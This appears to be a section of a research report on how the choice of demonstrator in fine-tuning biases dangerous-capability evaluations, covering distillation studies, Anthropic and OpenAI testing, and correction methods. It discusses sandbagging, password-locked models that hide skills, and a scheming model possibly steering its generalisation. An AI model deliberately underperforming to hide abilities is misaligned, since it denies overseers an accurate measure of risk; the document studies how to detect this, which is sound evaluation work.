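| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Small students did better with short solutions and large students with long ones. An evaluator who trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on long solutions would have reported a score 7 points lower than the model reached with short ones.

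The evidence that a demonstrator can be too *large* is much weaker. The biggest gap in favor of the smaller demonstrator, 3.5 points for the smallest student, comes mostly from a competition set of 40 problems. The student solved two of them after training on the large model's solutions and seven after training on the small model's. The Qwen students with 3 billion or more weights did at least as well with the larger demonstrator.

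Long solutions may hurt a small student partly because it fails to finish its answers. Li and colleagues describe one that kept repeating its reasoning and never stopped. That would be a spurious failure in METR's sense, and an evaluator could look for it by counting unfinished answers. Training on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones raised the 3-billion-weight student's score to 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone.

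### Large corrections and missing steps

The training formula explains why unfamiliar text changes a model so much. Before writing a token, the model gives every possible token *k* a raw score z_k, which it converts into a probability p_k. If the demonstrator's token is *y*, the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is

**∂(−log p_y)/∂z_k = p_k − 1[k = y]**

where the last term is 1 for the demonstrator's token and 0 for all others. The push on that token's raw score is therefore 1 − p_y. A token to which the model gave a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.1, and one at 1% gets a push of 0.99. The weights that have to change also serve the model's other skills, so thousands of large corrections can damage what it already did well.

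*Through the Valley*, a 2025 study, trained small models on long reasoning and measured such damage against the models before that training. After 8,000 examples, the accuracy of Gemma3-1B, which has 1 billion weights, had fallen to about a quarter of its starting value. Accuracy recovered with more examples, faster and more fully in larger models. With weak demonstrations, by contrast, adding more doesn't help. But thousands of further examples also give the model more chance to learn something new.

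The size of the corrections can't be the whole explanation. *MI-Distillation* (2026) found that long solutions cause larger and more concentrated weight changes than short ones, and that the difference grows with the size of the student. Yet in Li and colleagues' experiments, it was the larger students that benefited. They may have known enough mathematics to use the unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, a small student specialised in mathematics lost less from long solutions than a general one of the same size.

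A strong demonstrator may also skip steps that the student needs. Yang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), using tasks where a model runs commands on a computer. Four models each supplied 8,100 successful transcripts on the same tasks. The researchers counted how often each demonstrator looked at the relevant file or folder before changing something.

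| Demonstrator | Its own score | Turns per transcript | Actions after a relevant check | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The best and worst problem-solvers swapped places when ranked as demonstrators. Claude could often go straight to the right edit, so its transcripts rarely showed how to work out what to edit. When the researchers stopped the larger student from learning DeepSeek's relevant checks, its score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Leaving out the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1%. The checks seem to matter, but the 1.9-point difference between the two reduced scores could have other causes.

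Before training, the larger student solved only 3% or 4% of the test tasks, so every demonstrator helped, whether by elicitation or by teaching.

### Demonstrators of equal strength

Demonstrators that are equally good at a task can still produce students with very different scores. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on solutions from eleven reasoning models, using the same 5,000 mathematics problems each time. Some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B follow, where *surprisal* is the average of −log p over the demonstration tokens, computed by the student before training.

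| Demonstrator | Its own score | Surprisal | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 1.36 | 42.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 0.55 | 47.6 |

Three of these demonstrators scored within about a point of each other, but their students' scores ranged from 42.7 to 52.0. The student trained on the most surprising demonstrations scored lowest, but the highest-scoring student wasn't the one trained on the least surprising demonstrations.

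The researchers looked for text that the student wouldn't normally write but could easily have written. Suppose the student gives the demonstrator's token a probability of 2%. It might be the student's third choice or its fortieth, and the loss is the same. They therefore divide a solution's average rank (1 for the student's first choice) by its average surprisal:

**rank–surprisal ratio = average rank / average surprisal**

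In this example, the ratio for the single token is about 0.8 if the token is the third choice and 10 if it is the fortieth. A lower ratio is better. Across the five students, the ratio was a good predictor of how the scores ranked after training, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value. The result covers only mathematics and base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

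### The model's own answers

A model usually finds its own answers probable, so training on them asks for few large corrections. When the evaluator keeps only the correct ones, the average direction of the first update on a problem has a simple form. Write C for the set of correct answers and P(C) for the model's chance of giving one. Then

**E[∇ log p(y) | y ∈ C] = ∇ log P(C)**

The first step directly raises the chance of a correct answer, and none of it goes into copying somebody else's wording. (Later steps only approximate this, because the model changes while the stored answers stay the same.)

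When a model generates its own demonstrations, a problem that it never solves contributes none. Kim and colleagues' model, for instance, gained very little from its own correct answers. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) makes a related objection, that keeping only reasoning steps to which the student assigns high probability discards the demonstrator's most valuable ones, such as an unusual way to break up a problem. Self-generated demonstrations avoid a mismatch of style, but may therefore leave rarely used abilities hidden.

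### Models with their own way of reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often develop a distinctive style. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that demonstrations from a different model could disrupt this style. The study didn't measure this effect, but several papers from 2026 are relevant.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) trained a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights on solutions from three demonstrators. The demonstrator that was worst at the physics problems produced the largest improvement. The paper suggests that this demonstrator's reasoning was closest to the student's, so training refined the student's existing habits instead of replacing them.

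*TraceForge* (2026) kept a stronger model's answers but rewrote its reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. Scores rose by 3.7 and 7.1 points on two programming tests. With answers from a second strong model, reasoning in the family's style gave scores of about 60% on both tests, while reasoning in a generic style gave 4% and 7%. Style may not fully explain the low scores, because the generic reasoning often restated the answer without deriving it.

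*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) gives evidence that rewriting the demonstrations works better than starting from a model without a reasoning style. The base version of Qwen3-8B improved when trained on a stronger model's data, but it remained about 11% behind the finished reasoning model. The finished model did even better after training on data that it and the stronger model had written together.

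Demonstrations unlike a reasoning model's own output don't always hurt it. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to translate two languages for which little text exists. Training on synthetic reasoning together with correct translations raised its score by 18 to 19 points on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. But the model started from a low score, and training on the translations alone also helped a great deal. Learning a new style can do less harm to a model that reasons badly about a task than to one that already reasons well. An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability may not know which kind of model it has.

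### Scores and demonstrator strength

The eleven demonstrators in Yang, Lai and colleagues' study allow a rough check on whether stronger demonstrators produce higher-scoring students. The rank correlation between a demonstrator's own score and the student's is about zero (−0.04) for the smallest student, which has 3 billion weights, and about 0.5 for the largest, which has 14 billion. Eleven demonstrators are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the difference agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that larger students gain more from strong demonstrators.

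Large training sets can also work well. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), a 14-billion-weight model improved throughout training on 1.4 million demonstrations, most of which contained long reasoning, without catastrophic loss of its general abilities. However, few evaluators could collect that many demonstrations of a dangerous task.

In other studies, the best demonstrator is often an intermediate one. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest of several demonstrators produced the weakest student, at 19.7%, while one in the middle of the ranking produced the best, at 22.8%. When the demonstrator is a blend of a model that answers briefly and one that reasons at length, students typically do best with an intermediate blend, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026).

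So a stronger demonstrator doesn't always produce a higher score. It makes fewer mistakes for the model to copy and may teach it more, but its answers may be harder to imitate, which increases the elicitation shortfall. If a model scores 45 after training on an expert's demonstrations and 52 after training on a weaker model's, the evaluator shouldn't report 45 just because the expert knows more.

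## Whose demonstrations have evaluators used, and what did they report?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each fine-tuned a model on another model's demonstrations while testing it for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues report that Anthropic used an earlier Claude as the demonstrator in 2024. That Claude was probably weaker than the model being tested. In 2025, OpenAI used an unreleased model that was probably stronger than the one being tested. These choices would tend to bias the scores in opposite directions.

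### An earlier Claude as the demonstrator for Claude 3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards on a model to its measured abilities. According to *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic tested its frontier models before release for abilities in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in acting autonomously. It tested a new model once the model's training compute reached four times that of the last model tested, and it retested its most capable model every three months. Anthropic referred readers to its 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus for details.

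Anthropic used an earlier Claude's demonstrations to elicit Claude 3's weapons-related and cyber skills. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the evaluation's conclusion, given their own results with Llama 7B's answers. They don't mention which Claude wrote the demonstrations, how many there were, or how well that Claude did on the tests.

The demonstrator was probably weaker than Claude 3 on many tasks. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that Claude 3 Opus significantly outperformed Claude 2 on most text-only tasks. If the demonstrator was Claude 2 or an older model, Claude 3 was learning from a generally weaker model, though not necessarily one that was weaker at hacking or laboratory work.

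How much the criticism matters depends on how Anthropic used the demonstrations. If Anthropic kept only successful demonstrations, Claude 3 had fewer mistakes to copy than the models trained on Llama 7B's answers, although the remaining examples would have been mostly easy. Anthropic might also have tested Claude 3 with prompts alone and used the higher score, in which case weak demonstrations might not have helped but couldn't have lowered the result. If the main purpose was to stop Claude 3 from refusing, a weak demonstrator could have done that about as well as a strong one.

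Unlike the locked models, Claude 3 also hadn't been trained to give bad answers, so their shortfall is a poor guide to how large any shortfall in Claude 3's score would be. The criticism implies only that a low score would have been weak evidence that Claude 3 wasn't dangerous, not that it was.

A reader who knew the demonstrator's score could judge how serious this is. Putting the safety threshold in place of the ceiling in the formula for PGR, the share of the gap that a student closes, gives the recovery at which the model's real ability would sit exactly on the threshold:

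**break-even PGR = (student − weak) / (threshold − weak)**

Suppose a demonstrator scores 20, the model scores 32 after training, and extra safeguards start at 60. The break-even PGR is 12/40, or 0.3. If training recovered less than 30% of the gap between the demonstrator's score and the model's full capability, that capability is above the threshold. This is quite possible, since Burns and colleagues found PGRs from about 0.1 to above 0.5, depending on the task.

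If the demonstrator had scored 30 instead, the break-even PGR would be only 0.07. But a model that ends up two points above its demonstrator may simply have copied it closely, and close copying produces a PGR near zero, so the lower break-even PGR doesn't necessarily make this case safer. The threshold and the model's score are the same in both cases, so readers need the demonstrator's score to know which worry applies.

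### A precursor to o3 as the demonstrator for gpt-oss

OpenAI published a much fuller account of its tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers tried, before the release, to make the larger version as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, its own training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. Most of the training was reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrator.

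They also tried supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity. They trained gpt-oss on successful runs at capture-the-flag challenges by an internal precursor to o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded every message so that the text would be closer to what it would normally write. Neither version improved gpt-oss's score.

The paper's text doesn't give the number of successful runs or the precursor's score. The runs came from the high-school and uncategorised challenges, which were part of a training set of 264, so they covered fewer than 264 problems. The precursor was probably stronger than gpt-oss, because the finished o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on the cyber tests. But a precursor can be much worse than the finished model.

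It is unclear why the demonstrations didn't help. Mismatched wording seems unlikely to be the main reason, since rewording made no difference. But rewording doesn't change the sequence of actions, so if the precursor skipped checks that gpt-oss needed, the reworded runs would have skipped them too.

The demonstrations may also have been too easy. Wallace and colleagues measured the final result on professional-level challenges, but many of the demonstrations came from high-school challenges, which gpt-oss already did well on. A model learns little from demonstrations of problems it can already solve. On a harder test, which used five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, so even o3, OpenAI's strongest reference model, would have struggled to supply a successful demonstration.

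Wallace and colleagues favour a third explanation, that gpt-oss was already near its limit. OpenAI had trained it extensively to work as an agent, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. But METR classes some failures of this kind as spurious, including simple formatting errors and giving up with plenty of budget left, and expects a small amount of training to fix them. If METR is right, the fact that such failures remained after training suggests that some ability was still hidden. METR is less confident about a model that drops a particular approach too easily, because training it to persist can make it waste time elsewhere.

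More attempts did bring out more successes. To estimate how many attempts an adversary would need, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that gpt-oss solved at least once in *k* tries:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. By extrapolation, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

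OpenAI concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss was less capable overall than o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. If the precursor's runs had taught gpt-oss something new, its score would have been too high and the conclusion would still stand; only a score that was too low could overturn it. An inflated score would also have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate what those models could do, because they did not give them the same training.

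OpenAI used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional cyber challenges for the final score. This protects the cyber result from the checkpoint problem in the UK AI Security Institute's test, since a lucky checkpoint shouldn't have raised that score.

In biology, o3 helped create training tasks but did not write demonstrations. It inserted errors into written laboratory procedures, and reinforcement learning rewarded gpt-oss for finding them. Other training questions came from work with a biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this material takes more expertise than a novice has, so they treat the result as an upper bound on what a novice could get from the model. Few evaluators explain how their training data relates to the actor they have in mind.

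### What testing guidelines ask evaluators to report

METR's elicitation guidelines call for "at least basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, and general agency", but they don't specify who should write the examples. Under the guidelines, a failure is spurious if the model lacks a fact useful on every task, such as how its tools work, and real if the missing fact is specific to one task. The evaluator may supply the first kind of fact. Applied to demonstrations, this distinction would let a demonstrator show the model how the tools work, but not the trick that solves a particular type of problem.

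Under the guidelines, evaluators who have several fine-tuned versions of a model should also use the best one. This protects against a bad demonstrator, since the version trained on its demonstrations will usually score lower than the others. It also favours the demonstrator that taught the model the most, and the resulting score will partly reflect luck, as it does when evaluators pick the best checkpoint.

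METR followed the guidelines with a case study (METR, 2024) that measured how much different improvements raised the scores of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 195 tasks that ranged from programming to answering questions. OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's score from about 5% to about 30%. METR's better prompts and tools, together with a model that picked the best of eight possible actions, added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

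The model that picked actions for METR's agents was trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, but nobody demonstrated the tasks for fine-tuning. METR lists human demonstrations among the obvious techniques its agents didn't use and gives this as a reason its estimates might be too low, so readers can tell what kind of elicitation is missing from the score. The larger gain is harder to interpret because it came from OpenAI's training, which presumably included demonstrations, and METR doesn't describe who wrote them. Any outside evaluator who starts from a finished model likewise depends on the developer's demonstrators.

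UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises how the institute tries to get the best performance out of a model, with examples such as prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, programs that guide the model through a task, and groups of models that criticise each other. Fine-tuning on demonstrations isn't among these examples, but the institute did use Claude's transcripts in its auditing game. UK AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid leaking test data into training, and report both failed and successful attempts. It also wants elicitation to reflect what different malicious actors could manage, including their expertise in the subject. The choice of demonstrator is part of this, although UK AISI doesn't make that connection in the summary.

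A more recent best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, excludes agent evaluations and expert capability assessments. A demonstrator's skill is most likely to matter in these evaluations, because the tasks are long and few people can do them well. NAAIMES notes that many of its practices still apply to agents, and refers readers to other sources, including METR's protocol.

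In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They add that many such assumptions can't yet be justified well. The proposal doesn't mention demonstrators, but it would cover them, because adequate elicitation for a fine-tuned score depends partly on the demonstrator being good enough. A developer could support that claim by reporting who the demonstrator was, how many demonstrations it supplied, how they were filtered, and what the demonstrator scored on the same test. The developer wouldn't have to publish the demonstrations, which may themselves be hazardous.

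### Two system cards from 2026

Developers now publish most test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers automated tests in chemistry and biology as well as tests of autonomy. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports five cyber evaluations and further testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its cyber skill to general improvement.

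That statement is about how Anthropic trained the model it released, so it leaves open whether an evaluator fine-tuned a copy before testing it. If nobody did, the cyber scores have no demonstrator bias, but they could miss abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. Otherwise, a reader would need to know whose examples the copy learned from.

### The demonstrators compared

The table covers evaluations and experiments whose use of demonstrations is known. None of these evaluators measured the direction of bias, so the direction given is a judgement based on the demonstrator's relative strength.

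| Evaluator and date | Evaluated model | Demonstrator | Relative strength | Likely direction of bias | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024, as described by Greenblatt and colleagues | Claude 3 | An earlier Claude | Probably weaker | Down | Domains and type of demonstrator; the description has no count or score |
| METR, 2024 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents | None in METR's own improvements | Not applicable | Down, if demonstrations would have helped | METR names human demonstrations as a method it didn't use |
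| OpenAI, 2025, cybersecurity (Wallace and colleagues) | gpt-oss-120b | Precursor to o3, with and without rewording | Probably stronger | Up, though the score didn't improve | Source and filtering; no count or demonstrator's score in the text |
| UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, 2025 | Llama models with and without hidden abilities | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger | Up | One transcript per test, on a question Claude consistently got right |

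OpenAI's biology training isn't in the table because it used reinforcement learning.

### Why the likely error depends on the model's rank

Evaluators of an open-weight model can usually find a stronger closed model to write demonstrations. OpenAI used o3's precursor for gpt-oss, and the auditors used Claude for Llama. A stronger demonstrator can easily avoid wrong answers, but it can also easily pass on new knowledge, so the resulting score is more likely to be too high than too low. Inflation isn't inevitable, since gpt-oss gained nothing from its demonstrations.

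Whether the extra skill should count depends on who could get the same demonstrations. An adversary who can persuade a stronger closed model to demonstrate a dangerous task already has that model's help, and may have little use for the weaker one. Fine-tuning the weaker model is more worrying if the closed model refuses dangerous requests but demonstrates harmless tasks that need the same skills. Wallace and colleagues mention this possibility, since fine-tuning for ordinary scientific or security work could also increase dangerous abilities. The adversary could run an open-weight model trained this way on their own computers, where the closed model's developer couldn't cut off access.

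Evaluators of the strongest model have no stronger model to supply demonstrations. They can use an older model, as Anthropic did for Claude 3, or the model's own answers, or human experts. Experts may be the best of these, but Wallace and colleagues report an average expert accuracy of only 22% on a set of virology questions and an expert baseline of about 20% on a set of long-form biology questions. After OpenAI's training, gpt-oss exceeded that 20%. Since an open-weight model outscored experts on one test in 2025, evaluators of the strongest models in 2026 can't assume that an expert's demonstrations will be better than what the model can already do.

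These figures probably understate how good expert demonstrations could be. An expert writing a demonstration can choose a familiar problem, take time over it and check the answer. For one of its tests, OpenAI asked specialists to write questions about laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and a specialist who plants an error in their own procedure knows where it is. Experts may also make different mistakes from one another. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the answer that most experts chose was right 80% of the time. So a group of specialists, each writing about their own work, could be a much stronger demonstrator than the average expert. Such groups are expensive to assemble, and for some dangerous tasks only a few people have the experience.

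A model can also be too capable for experts to make good demonstrators in one subject, but far from that level in another. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all of their simulated networks, on which the models scored zero without hints. So in 2025 human demonstrators still had a clear advantage in that kind of hacking, as they did in finding faults in laboratory procedures.

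Even an expert who does better than the model may demonstrate a method that suits the model badly. Redwood Research suggests that models might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people. An expert tests one idea at a time because a person can't keep fifty in mind, while a model might do better by trying all fifty. Training the model on the expert's method could then lower its score, and no one would have a better demonstration to compare with the expert's.

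A developer may have access to a stronger model than any on the market. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than its Mythos 5 model. If Mythos 5 is better at chemical and biological tasks, Anthropic could fine-tune Opus 5 on its demonstrations, but an outside evaluator without full access to Mythos 5 could not. The same model might then score too high in its developer's tests and too low in an independent tester's.

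In its reporting rules, METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. An evaluator who used a weak demonstrator when a stronger one was available couldn't honestly declare this. But if no better demonstrator exists, as may be the case for the strongest model, the evaluator can make the declaration in good faith and still report a score far below what the model can do.

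## How can an evaluator measure the bias or reduce it?

An evaluator who has used only one demonstrator can't tell how much that choice affected the score. Training copies of the model on demonstrations from other sources shows how much the score depends on the source. Giving the same demonstrations to a control model helps estimate how much they taught. If a program can grade the answers, the evaluator can also train the model on its own attempts instead of outside demonstrations.

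### Comparing several demonstrators

The most direct check is to train separate copies of the model on different demonstrators' answers to the same problems, keeping the rest of the training unchanged. The evaluator then plots each copy's test score against its demonstrator's score on the same test. The table gives such results for three invented models.

| Demonstrator's own score | Model D after training | Model E after training | Model F after training |
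|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52 | 33 | 33 |
| 40 | 54 | 46 | 46 |
| 60 | 53 | 57 | 60 |
| 80 | 53 | 58 | 76 |

Model D scores about the same whoever wrote the demonstrations. The demonstrations probably did little more than show it the format and get it to attempt the task, so the evaluator can report 53 without worrying much about the demonstrator. Model E's score rises with stronger demonstrators and then levels off. The weak demonstrators lowered its score, and 58 is probably close to the highest score this kind of training can produce.

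Model F keeps improving, but the plot would look the same under two explanations. The model may have been able to score 76 all along, with the weaker demonstrators leaving much of that ability hidden, or the strongest demonstrator may have taught it that ability.

An evaluator of the strongest available model may have only demonstrators that score 20 and 40, and models E and F look identical with those. Still, a steep rise in a model's score from the weaker demonstrator to the stronger one is a useful warning that the higher score may not be the model's limit.

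Small differences between demonstrators are hard to detect. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 7. The test would need about 800 questions for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error. It can be shorter if every copy answers the same questions, because differences in question difficulty then cancel out. Training results also vary by chance, so each demonstrator needs several training runs.

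An evaluator can fill gaps in the plot by replacing some of a strong demonstrator's answers with wrong ones, which creates a demonstrator of middling strength. The wrong answers should come from a real weak model. When Burns and colleagues trained student models on randomly corrupted labels, the students scored well above the labels' accuracy, so random mistakes would make a weak demonstrator look less harmful than it is.

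The studies that compared four and eleven demonstrators were about how to train better models. In tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI came closest to such a comparison when it trained gpt-oss on one model's runs, with and without rewording. This varied the style of the runs but not the strength of the demonstrator.

### Trying the demonstrator on a locked copy

An evaluator can also test a demonstrator on a model whose latent ability is known. For a test of hacking, the evaluator could take a copy of the model, make it show its skill at ordinary network administration only when given a password, and then try to recover that skill by training the copy on the demonstrator's answers. If the copy scores 70 with the password, 20 without it, and 45 without it after training, the demonstrator recovered half of the hidden ability. Training on the same demonstrator's answers may well leave the model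 far below its full ability on the hacking test too.

The password score has to be a fair measure of what the original model could do. Oak, a model from the UK AI Security Institute's test, would not meet this requirement, because its password score was far below the original model's. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the password score as the ceiling for judging elicitation methods, on the grounds that the password restores the original model's behaviour almost perfectly.

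The lock also has to be strong enough. In the same paper, a short run of 300 training steps at a low learning rate failed to lock the model, which behaved the same on average as a mixture of its locked and unlocked versions. The evaluator should also use separate questions for locking, elicitation and scoring. When Le and colleagues tested their method of editing a model's internal activity, they fitted it on about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged answers, used none of the 160 to 240 questions from the locking stage, and scored the result on a separate test set.

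The recovery rate is only a rough guide to the real test, because a locked copy may imitate a weak demonstrator more readily than the original model would, and fine-tuning may bring out the hidden skill more easily on one task than on the other.

### Subtracting a control model's gain

A locked copy helps with the shortfall, but a strong demonstrator's more likely error is teaching. Rearranging the equation for the fine-tuned score gives

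**fine-tuned score − teaching gain = latent ability − elicitation shortfall**

The evaluator can estimate the teaching gain by training a control model that lacks the skill on the same demonstrations. Suppose the tested model's score rises from 25 to 58 and the control's rises from 10 to 22. The control gained 12 points, so the tested model's corrected score is 58 − 12 = 46. This is an estimate of its latent ability if the demonstrations were good enough to elicit all of that ability. Otherwise, the latent ability is higher.

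This assumes that both models learn equally well from the demonstrations. If the model under test learns *r* times as much as the control, then

**corrected score = fine-tuned score − r × control's gain**

| How much the tested model learns, relative to the control (*r*) | Teaching gain | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much (0.5) | 6 | 52 |
| The same (1) | 12 | 46 |
| Twice as much (2) | 24 | 34 |

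If extra safeguards start at 40, the corrected score stays above the threshold as long as *r* is below 1.5. An evaluator who can't measure *r* can at least report this break-even value, so readers can judge whether a difference in learning that large is plausible.

It is hard to guess whether *r* is above or below 1. A more capable model may learn more from a demonstration because it understands what the control can't follow. But it may also learn less because it already knows most of the content.

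### Equal training before a comparison

Giving models the same training before comparing them has a precedent in ordinary benchmarking. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. At the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of multistep mathematics problems.

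The researchers suspected that the newer models scored higher because they had seen more material that resembled the tests, so they fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

To check the method, the researchers created a similar gap on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same kind of data, which put the copies about 9 points ahead of the untouched models on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

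Equal training makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show what either model could do beforehand. After 600,000 examples, much of a model's score may come from the training. An evaluator could still use the approach to argue that a new model is no more capable than one already judged safe, since both would have learned from the same demonstrator. This would avoid the subtraction, but it assumes the two models learn roughly equally well.

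The results also cast doubt on the assumption of equal learning. Older models gained much more from the same data than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than random guessing improved by ten points or more. A control model that has seen little material like the test might also gain more than the model under test. Subtracting the control's whole gain would then make the corrected score too low.

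### Choosing a control

Some of a control's gain may come from elicitation. The benign reference model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* improved on reasoning problems even when its one demonstration was about programming, so treating that gain as teaching and subtracting it would probably overcorrect the score. An evaluator can allow for this by training a second copy of the control on demonstrations with the same format but a different subject. If that copy gains 7 of the 12 points in the example above, only about 5 points came from the subject matter, and the corrected score is 53 instead of 46.

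An evaluator can also easily misjudge whether a control model lacks the skill. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) gives an example with multiplication of five-digit numbers. A model solved 0.2% of 300 problems under a tight limit on answer length, but was right in 75% of attempts on a handful of problems when allowed 8,192 tokens. Fine-tuning on worked solutions then raised its score under the tight limit by 66 points. An evaluator who had used this model as a control would have attributed most of that rise to teaching, although the model could already do many of the multiplications with enough space.

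A model whose developer has tried to remove the skill is a risky control for a similar reason. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of research showing that such removal often only hides an ability. When demonstrations bring the ability back, the control's gain comes from elicitation.

The best control would be a model of the same size and design, pretrained the same way but without data on the relevant subject. Few outside evaluators could obtain one, so they will usually have to use a smaller or older model. Using two or three controls would at least show how much the correction depends on the choice of control.

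### Testing topics that the demonstrations leave out

An evaluator who has no control can look for teaching by testing the model on topics that the demonstrations don't cover. Solutions to algebra problems, for example, contain few facts about geometry. If training on them raises a model's geometry score as much as its algebra score, they probably changed how it approaches problems in general and didn't supply much new knowledge.

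Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on 512 good demonstrations from a single part of a task. They divided MATH into algebra, geometry and numbers, and separately into four bands of difficulty. They divided MMLU into science and technology, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. On MATH, demonstrations from one part worked as well as demonstrations from all parts. On MMLU, transfer was usually good but depended on the subject. They also locked one model on both coding and mathematics, and found that demonstrations from one could unlock the other.

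They then made the transfer harder by giving each subject its own password. During locking, the models were trained to answer badly if the prompt contained another subject's password, which taught them to treat the subjects separately. Good demonstrations from one subject still unlocked the others about as well as before. The researchers suggest that answering correctly in general is a more salient behaviour for the model than doing so only in biology. The separate locks were also weaker, especially for difficulty levels, which a model can't easily tell apart.

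The models also underperformed on a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking data, and demonstrations from that subject were no more efficient at unlocking them. So an evaluator can't assume that a model will perform at its full ability on a topic just because nobody trained it to fail there.

The evaluator could divide the topics at random, write demonstrations for one half, fine-tune the model on them, and compare the gains on the two halves. Suppose the score rises by 30 points on the covered topics and by 24 on the others. Facts specific to the covered topics can't easily explain the 24-point gain, though they may explain the additional 6 points on the covered topics. Repeating the training with the halves swapped would show whether one half was easier to improve on.

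Teaching can produce wide transfer, because a general method such as checking each step can help on every topic. A model that sandbags on only one subject, as Oak did with hacking, may not respond to demonstrations from other subjects, so narrow transfer doesn't prove teaching. Roger and Greenblatt warn that the wide transfer they found may be too optimistic, because a scheming model might steer how it generalises.

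An evaluator can also separate knowledge from familiarity with the test by changing the question format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rescored MMLU without listing the options as A to D, instead choosing the answer to which each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models' lead over older ones fell from about 7 points to less than 1, so the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily have more knowledge. Similarly, if a model scores well in another format before fine-tuning, demonstrations that raise its multiple-choice score have probably taught it little about the subject.

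### Training on the model's own graded answers

If a program can tell which of the model's own answers are correct, the evaluator can train the model on those instead of a demonstrator's answers, which keeps the demonstrator's errors and knowledge out of the training data. The simplest version does this once. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated the process, so that each improvement helped the model produce better answers for the next round.

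One of their methods, *expert iteration*, repeats these steps:

1. The current model answers 640 problems once each.
2. A grader scores every answer, and the researchers keep the best 64, choosing at random among ties.
3. They fine-tune the model on those 64 answers, and the resulting model starts the next round.

They ran 50 rounds, so the model produced 32,000 answers in all. For comparison, they trained models on filtered answers from the weak policy, which never improves.

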